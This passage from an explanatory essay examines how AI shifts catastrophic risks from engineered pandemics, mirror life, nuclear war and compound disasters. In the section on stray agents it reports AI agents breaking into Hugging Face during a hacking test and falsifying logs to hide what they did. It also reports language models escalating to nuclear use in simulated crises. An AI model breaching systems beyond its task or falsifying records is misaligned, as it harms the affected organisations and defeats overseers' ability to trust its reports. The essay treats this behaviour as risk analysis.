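These epidemics would not necessarily be global catastrophes, because the threshold of 100,000 deaths is 8,000 times lower than a tenth of humanity. In GovAI's figures, the rise in the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly 1.4 million for each extra epidemic. With that average, no more than about one epidemic in 570 could kill 800 million people, even if all the others killed nobody. If one in 570 did, an annual chance of 1.0% would give lone attackers about a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100. This estimate depends on how severe GovAI allowed its worst cases to be, and the true average death toll could be higher.

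In the starting set, engineered pathogens have a 1% to 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Attackers of the kind GovAI describes account for little of that risk, so most of it must come from states, accidents in advanced laboratories, or organisms worse than anything in nature.

### Organisms worse than natural ones

So far the argument has been about AI giving more people the ability that experts already have. AI may also let experts do things that nobody can do now, and this is probably the more important change when assessing global catastrophe.

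SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) mentions that a Stanford team under Brian Hie used Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, to design a virus that attacks bacteria. The team built about 300 whole genomes based on a well-known natural virus, and 16 of them worked. This shows that a model can write a complete, working viral genome, but not that it could design a pandemic virus. The virus has only about 5,400 letters of genetic code, less than half as many as influenza, and the researchers could test each design in a dish of bacteria. Nobody can tell from a sequence alone how well a new virus would spread among people, and finding out would take experiments that are hard to do or to hide.

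That obstacle could shrink as design tools learn from more data. A study funded by the American military concluded that such tools could one day make pathogens more transmissible and more resistant to treatment, according to Hindustan Times. Using these tools once required a specialist, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run some design work on their own, and that experts can use them to try many more designs than before.

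Mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, are a more extreme possibility. Immune systems and the enzymes that break down dead matter work largely by recognising the shapes of molecules, so both might fail against such bacteria. Amodei describes a worst case in which mirror organisms crowd out all other life. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much of the food around them, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. The scientists who warned about these bacteria in 2024 did not think a shortage of usable food would reliably stop them, and recommended that nobody try to make them.

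Nobody can make a living mirror organism today. The person most likely to try is a researcher with a good purpose, since mirror-image medicines could last longer in the body, but chemists can make such medicines without a mirror organism. A lone attacker is less likely to try because they would lack the means and would be among the victims. The project would take a skilled laboratory years, so regulators enforcing a ban would have only a few laboratories to watch, at least until AI makes the work much easier.

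An assessment should treat mirror life as a separate entry, with one estimate of the chance that someone creates a mirror bacterium by a given date and another of the chance that it would thrive outside the laboratory. Better AI could make it more likely that someone creates one. Whether it would thrive is a question of biology that research might settle without anyone making the organism. If the answer is reassuring, the estimated risk from mirror life could fall almost to zero, whatever happens with AI.

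### Screening, detection and vaccines

Most people who want to build a virus have to buy DNA, because companies make it to order far more easily than a beginner could. The companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works against both an attacker with a doctorate and one who relies on any chatbot. But Amodei notes that no American federal law required screening when he wrote, and that 36 of 38 suppliers in a test by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

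AI design makes screening harder, since an altered gene may do the same job while looking unlike anything on the list. In 2025 a team at Microsoft designed 76,000 altered versions of dangerous sequences to show how they could get past the checks. The makers of the screening software then updated it to catch most of them. The team never made the sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Making them might have looked like developing a weapon, and throughout this field, the experiments that would measure the danger often should not be done.

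AI companies can also refuse dangerous requests and run a separate filter on their models' output. Amodei says that for some Anthropic models the filter accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running them. Nothing requires companies to use a filter, so a competitor can save that money by leaving it out. Filters also have gaps. According to a New York Times report retold by SFist, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, described a chatbot that volunteered details of an attack he had not asked about. The companies reply that such answers contain only public information and would not enable anyone to do real harm. The safeguards in the institute's influenza scenario also required developers to keep the weights of leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Several developers publish the weights of capable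 models, so this condition doesn't hold, and the 0.4% is better read as a target than as a forecast.

If prevention fails, the outcome depends on how quickly people detect and respond to the outbreak. An infection whose cases double every five days grows a millionfold in 100 days, and 100 days would be very fast for producing a new vaccine. Finding the outbreak at 10 cases instead of 1,000 gains about 33 days. AI can help researchers design a vaccine sooner, but it helps much less with shortening trials or with filling and delivering billions of doses. Amodei expects attackers to keep their advantage over defenders for now. Clean indoor air and good masks work even against a pathogen that nobody has identified. They would also reduce the danger from natural pandemics, so an assessor who lowers the estimate for engineered pandemics because of them should lower the estimate for natural ones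 too.

### Heritable change in humans

Doctors already edit the genes of living patients, and in 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor made for his particular mutation. Those changes are not meant to pass to the patients' children, but changes to an embryo do. The only widely known children from edited embryos are three girls born in China in 2018 and 2019 after experiments by the scientist He Jiankui. He tried to make them resistant to HIV by copying a natural mutation, but the edits did not reproduce it, and a court sent him to prison. More than 70 countries prohibit creating children from edited embryos, though a few American start-ups have raised money to develop the practice.

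Some fertility clinics and testing companies already sell estimates of each embryo's chances of disease, and a few also predict height or intelligence, so that parents can choose among embryos. Picking the best of ten would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average, according to one 2019 estimate, and often less in practice. Thousands of genes affect traits like height and intelligence, each only slightly, so editing a few would achieve little, and editing hundreds safely is far beyond anyone's ability in 2026. AI could improve both the predictions and the editing tools. In 2024 the company Profluent announced that a gene editor designed by AI had worked in human cells. But researchers would still have to wait for children to grow up to learn what a change had done.

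The danger from editing children's genes would grow slowly. About 130 million children are born each year. If 1% of them carried an edit, far more than the handful born so far, there would be about 26 million edited people after 20 years, or 0.3% of humanity, while a virus can infect that many people in weeks. The harm from a bad edit would usually appear in some families long before the edit was common, and people could stop using it. The main exception would be an edit that very many parents had chosen and whose harm appeared late in life or only when a new disease arrived.

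Most of the feared harms are social. Rich parents might buy advantages that others can't afford, employers or schools might favour edited children, and governments might pressure couples who would rather leave their children's genes alone. These harms could occur even if the technology worked poorly. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century based on bad theories about heredity. The separate, unequal human species that Joy fears would require large differences between groups that seldom had children together over many generations.

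An assessor who describes heritable genetic change in words rather than numbers should also name the developments that would justify a numerical estimate, such as a government making embryo selection compulsory or a safe method of making hundreds of edits at once.

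## Tracing how AI changes the danger of war

AI could help people make an engineered virus who could never have made one before, but it won't give them nuclear arsenals. It could change how the nine nuclear-armed governments judge their rivals, how safe they think their own weapons are, and how long they have to think in a crisis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, treat such effects as a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. They think an AI arms race could make governments cooperate less and fight more, even if nobody ever builds a system as capable as a person.

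### The danger without AI

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, but inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. No such treaty has covered China, which is enlarging its arsenal. Governments that can't inspect a rival's forces have to guess what those forces can do, and AI increases the number of things they have to guess.

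In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, the median nuclear expert gave a 4.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Experienced forecasters gave 1%. If the annual risk stays constant, these figures imply about 15% and 4% by 2100. The starting set gives a 4% to 10% chance of a far worse event, a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, so the forecasters' estimate suggests even 4% may be too high. But they made their forecasts before New START expired, and a constant rate doesn't account for any effect AI might have later in the century.

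### Fear that a rival's lead will be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could lead to war. A country with sole control of such a system might invent weapons and defences that made every other arsenal useless. Its rivals could not rely on its promise never to use them, so they would have a motive to attack while their own weapons still worked.

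Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, reply that such a lead is unlikely because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be enough if one side's AI began doing all the research on its successors, because progress might then be too fast for the other side ever to catch up. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether even artificial general intelligence would change the nuclear balance.

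History gives some reason to doubt that the motive would be enough to make a government attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own, but the government refused. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Governments have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But no leader in these cases expected a rival to gain the power to disarm everyone else, so fear of AI might be a stronger motive.

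The belief that AI will be decisive can be enough to start a war, even if it is wrong. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that affect the risk of such an attack. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

The following invented estimates, each of which assumes that everything above it has happened, show how an assessor might put a number on this route by 2100:

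- A nuclear-armed government comes to believe that a rival's AI project will soon leave it defenceless: 25%
- It attacks the project with bombs or missiles: 20%
- The fighting turns nuclear: 10%
- The nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity: 40%

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.2%

Someone who expects superintelligence soon might raise the first two estimates to 75% and 40%, which gives 1.2%. If risks are counted by their first cause, either figure belongs under war, though the published estimates for AI may already include some of that risk.

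### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make this fear less dangerous by turning it into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, governments would warn that they will disrupt any rival project that looks close to giving one country dominance. They would start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

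Sabotage of this kind is feasible, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja say that data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, that most AI laboratories have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a partial precedent because it did not start a war. But Iran was much weaker than the countries behind the attack, and it replaced the machines.

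Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well press on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. Their reply is a reasonable case for expecting sabotage to slow a project, but it only partly answers the doubt about deterrence.

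David Abecassis objects that AI systems improving their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Both estimates are speculative because nobody has yet seen such a process.

Other critics fear that poor intelligence or a rival's unexpected progress would lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. The incentive would indeed exist anyway, but a government that has already planned sabotage and justified it in public will probably find it easier to carry out.

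They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, since its purpose is to stop the project rather than to punish. This may be MAIM's most dangerous feature, because a third country with little AI of its own could sabotage an American project and let China take the blame.

The Cold War comparison can support opposite policies. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so that no one can make a secure bid for dominance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, combined with mutual restraint and reassurance. Protecting missiles helped to keep the peace because a missile that survives an attack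 threatens only retaliation. An AI project that survives might go on to achieve dominance, so protecting it could alarm a rival more. Resilience is therefore the better policy if the country that comes second can still defend itself, but is dangerous otherwise.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. When the model also includes dangers that threaten both sides, such as AI that escapes control, cooperation becomes possible. These results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, so they can't show what real governments would do, but they suggest that the two sides' view of their shared danger matters as much as their view of each other.

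### Weapons that can no longer hide

A government that expects some of its nuclear weapons to survive any attack has no need to fire first. Many governments rely on hiding these weapons in submarines or on mobile missile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could find them by picking out faint traces in huge amounts of sensor data. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four contests through which AI could reshape warfare.

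During the Cold War, American listening devices on the seabed tracked many Soviet submarines, so hiding at sea has failed before. Missile launchers on trucks have proved harder to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile launchers without a confirmed kill. Sensors are far better now, but AI can also help the side that is hiding, for instance by planning routes and decoys.

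The attacker needs near-perfect results. If a country has 100 truck-mounted launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, five survive on average, and the attacker destroys all of them only 0.6% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, the attacker destroys all of them only 37% of the time. These figures assume that whether one launcher survives doesn't depend on whether the others do. If AI helped the attacker break into the network that tells the trucks where to go, the attacker might find all of them at once. Small arsenals are also more exposed. Britain usually has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an attacker who could follow it would have overcome most of the difficulty of destroying Britain's nuclear force.

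AI could therefore make war more likely well before it enabled one country to reliably disarm another. Fear alone of losing its weapons might lead a government to build more of them, keep them on higher alert, or plan to launch them as soon as its sensors indicated an attack.

### Less time to decide

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. An AI system that analyses warnings faster could give a person in his position more time to think, but it could also lead commanders to expect an answer in seconds.

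CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict before anyone means them to. The closest real example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices dropped by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but two hostile armies have no common authority that could halt the fighting.

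The best objection is that a government gains little from deciding quickly if its weapons would survive an attack. It can wait for the first explosion, or for a second assessment, and still retaliate. The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from the fear of losing the weapons, so the danger from fast decisions depends on how well governments can hide their arsenals.

#### Crises played by language models

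Officials may also ask language models for advice, and researchers have begun to test what advice they would get. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation and predicted each other's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

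In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 16, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

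In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much less aggressive answers. They gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

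Part of the difference between the studies arises because a game with many decisions has many chances for a nuclear strike. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions in each. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. For 95% of games to include one, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. The rest of the difference must come from other things, such as the choice of models, the way a crisis builds up over several turns, and the instructions. In one of Payne's scenarios, the instructions to a leader included the line "this opportunity may not come again".

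None of these figures should be used to estimate what human leaders would do. Models have nothing at stake beyond the game, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Their answers are also unstable. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and the models chose nuclear threats or strikes three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that models have trouble with long-term memory and can misreport their own reasoning. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, but they cite an earlier war game about the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

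The simulations are better evidence about the advice models might give. An official who asks a model for options only once will not see how different another answer might have been. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats could also make such threats seem more normal.

### Agents that nobody ordered to attack

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. They falsified logs to hide what they were doing. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Neither incident is known to have caused a crisis between states. The first involved two American companies, and the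 second an American company and the government of a close ally.

The same behaviour would be more dangerous if an American AI agent got into a Chinese military network during a standoff between the two navies. Falsified logs would look like the work of a spy agency. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. During a similar delay, an American president could sincerely deny the attack, not knowing that American software was responsible.

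In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers entered American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The hackers were two teenagers in California and another in Israel. The United States identified them without attacking anyone, and governments have so far answered even serious hacking by other states mostly with sanctions, criminal charges and hacking of their own. This restraint is the best reason to think a stray AI agent would not start a war by itself.

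Crisis games with human players could provide better evidence. RAND has run one such game four times. Participants played the president's senior advisers and had to recommend a response to a massive cyberattack before the government knew who was behind it.

The number of incidents also matters, because AI agents could cause far more of them than spies ever have. Suppose there are 100 serious intrusions across borders by 2100. If 5% happen during a military crisis, 2% of those lead to fighting, and 1% of those fights become a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, the chance of such a war is about 0.1%. With 1,000 intrusions, it would be about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the risk grows with the number of intrusions, so a single harmless incident is weak reassurance.

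### What could make war less likely

AI could improve warning systems by checking satellite, radar and other data against one another, which might catch a mistake like the one in 1983. It could also help verify treaties. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite pictures found more than a hundred new missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert, and AI could search far more pictures than people can. But software that helps inspectors count mobile launchers can also help an attacker locate them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest similar checks on AI itself, such as verifying where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

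Even a modest improvement could outweigh some of the new dangers. If better warning and verification cut the risk of catastrophic nuclear war from all other causes by a tenth, a 4% risk would fall to 3.6%. This drop of 0.4 percentage points is larger than the 0.2% and 0.1% in the first versions of the two examples, but smaller than the roughly 1% in their more pessimistic versions. An assessor can therefore reasonably leave the starting range for nuclear war at 4% to 10%, while acknowledging that AI could raise or lower the true risk.

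Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The American government's statement covered only the decision to use them. AI can still shape what leaders see and which options they consider. Petrov dismissed the satellite warning because he had reasons to doubt it, but a person who sees only an AI's conclusion may have no such reasons.

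The two countries have also been trying to set up an emergency channel for AI. At their first attempt, during talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not specify which incidents the channel covers.

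By mid-November, there was little sign that the channel was in operation. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models before release. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

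Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before one country warns the other. Even then, a warning could come only after a company had noticed what its AI agents were doing. The other government would also have to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary.

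## Allowing for a society weakened by an earlier crisis

The links described so far connect particular dangers through soot, laboratory advice or a missile warning. A disaster can also make a later one worse without any direct link between them, by leaving people poorer, cutting off supplies, destroying trust in officials or keeping the government busy elsewhere.

All of these have happened on a smaller scale. In September 2017, Hurricane Maria cut power to factories in Puerto Rico that made much of the American supply of small saline bags, and hospitals on the mainland ran short during a severe flu season. By the time the war in Ukraine raised fuel and food prices in 2022, Sri Lanka had lost its tourism income to Covid, and its government had cut taxes and briefly banned chemical fertiliser. The government had almost no foreign currency left, and it defaulted on its debts.

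Ebola broke out in 2018 in eastern Congo, where people had lived through more than two decades of war. In a survey of two affected cities, about a quarter of people said that Ebola was not real. The outbreak killed nearly 2,300 people. Over roughly the same period, measles killed more than 6,000 people in Congo, mostly small children, while foreign money and attention went largely to Ebola.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, use a formula that fits these cases:

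risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside threat, vulnerability is a weakness within society, and exposure is the amount of contact between them. Failed institutions and distrust of authorities count as vulnerabilities. Congo's wars made people harder to protect from Ebola without making the virus more infectious. The formula is more useful for sorting causes than for calculating, since distrust has no agreed unit.

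### Telling the links apart

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, illustrates compound disasters with the deadliest accident in aviation history, which contains four kinds of link between events. In March 1977, a bomb closed the main airport on Gran Canaria, and controllers diverted its flights to a smaller airport on Tenerife. Parked planes blocked the taxiway there, so departing planes had to taxi along the runway. Fog came down, and a jumbo jet taking off without permission hit another that was still taxiing, killing 583 people.

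| Link | Test | At Tenerife |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Without the first disaster, would the second have happened, and been as bad? | Without the bomb, neither plane would have been there |
| Risk factor | Does this condition make the same mistake or threat more likely, or more harmful? | With the taxiway blocked, a pilot who took off too early could hit a plane on the runway |
| Common cause | When the shared condition stays the same, does one failure still make the other more likely? If it doesn't, the condition explains the link | Fog hid the planes from each other and from the control tower |
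| Coincidence | Does the second event happen just as often when the first has not? | The bomb did nothing to bring the fog |

The terms "risk factor" and "cascade" overlap. A pandemic that exhausts a country's nurses is a risk factor for every later emergency, and if a later emergency kills more people as a result, the two disasters form a cascade. Two disasters can also coincide when neither made the other more likely, and the harm can then be much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone.

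An assessor who counts by first cause lists all the deaths in a cascade under the disaster that began it. A risk factor has no entry of its own but raises the estimates for the dangers it affects. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "cascading" differently, to describe a risk whose harm spreads by itself, as an epidemic does, rather than one disaster leading to another.

### Three layers of defence

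Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort humanity's defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing into a global one, and resilience allows enough people to survive and rebuild. For any one threat:

chance of extinction = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Both g and e are conditional probabilities.

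The best layer to strengthen depends on the threat. A large asteroid does global damage at once, so g is close to 100% and money is better spent on spotting asteroids and securing food supplies. An epidemic starts small, so a quick response can do a lot. Halving any of the three numbers halves the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending where halving is easiest. Since the easy improvements in any one layer run out, a large budget should usually cover all three.

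Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time. The three together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of threats. If a crisis raises each failure rate to 20%, then 0.8% get through, eight times as many. Each layer still works 80% of the time, so people looking at only one of them might not notice how much the combined protection has weakened.

The eightfold increase applies to extinction. The chance of a global catastrophe rises fourfold, from 1% to 4%, because a threat has to get past only prevention and response to become one. This increase is smaller if the crisis leaves either layer intact.

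Average failure rates understate the danger. Suppose that society is weakened in this way for one year in ten, and that a threat is as likely in a weak year as in any other. Over the long run, 0.17% of threats get past all three layers, and almost half of those do so in the weak years. Calculating from each layer's average failure rate, 11%, would give only 0.13%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers and between risks. They discuss these separately and warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. If the dangers are independent, the starting estimates give a 0.2% to 3.4% chance of two or more global catastrophes by 2100. If the first catastrophe doubled the chance of every other kind for the rest of the century, that range would rise to about 0.4% to 6%.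 The chance of at least one would stay the same, because the weakening begins only after the first. Smaller crises are much more common, and they can also make a first global catastrophe more likely.

### The double catastrophe

A defence against one danger can become a weakness when another strikes. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, work through an example involving solar geoengineering, in which people would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. No government does this today. The scenario has four steps:

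1. Greenhouse gases keep building up, and governments start spraying. This might cost only several billion dollars a year.
2. The spraying holds temperatures steady while emissions continue, so the amount of warming it hides keeps growing.
3. A pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster leaves nobody able to continue, and the particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years.
4. The hidden warming arrives at about 2°C per decade, roughly ten times the rate when the paper appeared.

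Survivors of the collapse might otherwise get by on manual farming, as people did for most of history. With temperatures rising this fast, they might not know what to plant, and every few years they might need crops that nobody nearby had. Baum and colleagues can't rule out either human extinction or the survivors adapting and building a stronger civilization.

How big the first disaster must be to stop the spraying depends on who is doing it. A single country might stop after a local war or a change of government, but other countries, still intact, could take over or phase the spraying out slowly. If many capable countries shared the work, neither world war would have been large enough to interrupt it, even counting the 1918 influenza with the first, because countries such as the United States kept their industry.

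The sudden warming is usually called termination shock, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists it among three global catastrophic risks of geoengineering. Parker (2018) objected that people were calling it one of the greatest risks when hardly anyone had studied how likely it was. Parker concluded that with backup equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries, the system should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes. The warming would also take some months to begin, which leaves time to restart the system. But Baum and colleagues are concerned with the most extreme catastrophes, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

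Baum and colleagues reduce the decision to a comparison. If spraying removes the danger from climate change, and only a collapse could interrupt it, it makes the permanent destruction of civilization less likely when:

chance that climate change alone destroys civilization > chance of a collapse that stops the spraying × added chance that the warming makes the collapse permanent

Ord's estimate for climate change, 1 in 1,000, can stand in for the left side. If the chance of a large enough collapse is 2% (an invented figure), the two sides are equal when the sudden warming adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the collapse is permanent. Above that, spraying does more harm than good by this standard. No one can say whether the true figure is above or below 5 points because, as Baum and colleagues admit, almost nothing is known about how an already collapsed society would cope with such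 warming.

The comparison also leaves out how spraying would affect emissions. People might stop cutting them because the planet felt cooler, or cut them faster for fear of termination shock. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses an economic model that treats hidden warming as an "ecological debt" and termination as a default on it. In the model, geoengineering on its own discourages research into clean energy and carbon removal. The risk of termination partly restores the incentive, mainly for carbon removal, because only removal can eliminate the debt. A model can't show that investors would behave this way, but it suggests that hiding the risk of termination would make the eventual shock worse.

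The first disaster could also change the second one directly. Soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet just as the spraying of reflective particles stopped. Survivors might then face a sudden cold spell, followed by rapid warming as the soot and the particles cleared. Together, these could be harder to live through than either alone.

### Studying the whole system

Baum and colleagues use their scenario to argue that such dangers must be assessed together, and a growing number of researchers agree. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a recent "third wave" of research that focuses less on how one trigger leads to one calamity and more on weaknesses in closely connected systems.

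Some research concerns "polycrisis", in which crises in systems such as finance, food and energy worsen one another and do more harm together than they would separately. Canada's Cascade Institute has a project on the subject. Its founder, Thomas Homer-Dixon, and several colleagues had earlier described "synchronous failure", in which slow stresses build up in several places at once until one shock can set off a cascade of failures.

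A 2023 study for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction looked for hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. According to *What could go wrong?*, a review of such lists, the researchers surveyed experts about 302 hazards and selected ten, including volcanic aerosols, deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons and armed conflict. They treated climate change and AI as forces that affect many hazards. The selected hazards tend to share traits such as growing exponentially, getting past the usual emergency response, and eroding trust and cooperation. On this view, lost trust is both an effect of a disaster and part of how it becomes global.

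*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the study of existential risk for its "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment", which Cremer and Kemp think fall short of best practice in disaster reduction and climate science. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that advice meant to prevent a catastrophe does more harm than good. They think a small, unrepresentative group has too much influence over which risks count, so they want the public to take part in those judgements. Liu and colleagues add that an easy fix for one hazard, such as more capacity to make vaccines, can give politicians a false sense of security while society remains fragile.

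These criticisms apply to any table that gives each danger its own row. Leaving out an interaction means assuming it has no effect, which is also a guess and often a bad one.

Nobody knows how to estimate the effect of each crisis on the others. Five dangers make 10 pairs, and the UN study's ten hazards make 45. The longest list in *What could go wrong?* has 153 possible crises, which make 11,628 pairs, even ignoring the order of the crises and combinations of three. The World Economic Forum has published a map of such links, with inequality among the most influential risks, but it is based on the opinions of about 900 survey respondents, not measurements of the links.

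A model with thousands of adjustable links can also explain any outcome afterwards, because its users can assume the links were strong if a crisis spread and the system was resilient if it didn't. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario shows what could plausibly happen, not what is likely.

Researchers can make a systemic claim testable by stating in advance what it predicts. For example, they might predict that the districts where trust in officials fell most during one epidemic will have the lowest vaccination rates in the next. If vaccination rates in those districts are as high as elsewhere, the claim is wrong. For now, an assessor will probably learn more from estimating a few such links carefully than from mapping them all.

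### When a crisis helps

Disasters can also lead people to improve their defences. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a relative of Covid, killed 38 people in South Korea. After widespread criticism of its slow response, the government changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020 they approved a Covid test about two weeks after the country's first case. The reform was so useful partly because the next disaster was a similar virus, and it would not have helped Korea prepare for a war.

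A crisis can also slow a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, but the programme lost funding in the economic collapse after the country broke up in 1991. The collapse also left thousands of weapons scientists short of work, and the United States and other countries paid for civilian research partly to stop them from selling their skills elsewhere. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would probably set back AI by years. But war can also speed up a technology that governments expect to help them win, as it did when the United States built the atomic bomb in about three years during the Second World War.

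Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions during a pandemic could hinder people planning an attack, although the same restrictions might delay research on a treatment. An assessor can allow for both effects by estimating the number of threats separately from the strength of the defences. If a crisis halves the number of attempted attacks but doubles the failure rates of both prevention and response, twice as many attacks become global catastrophes.

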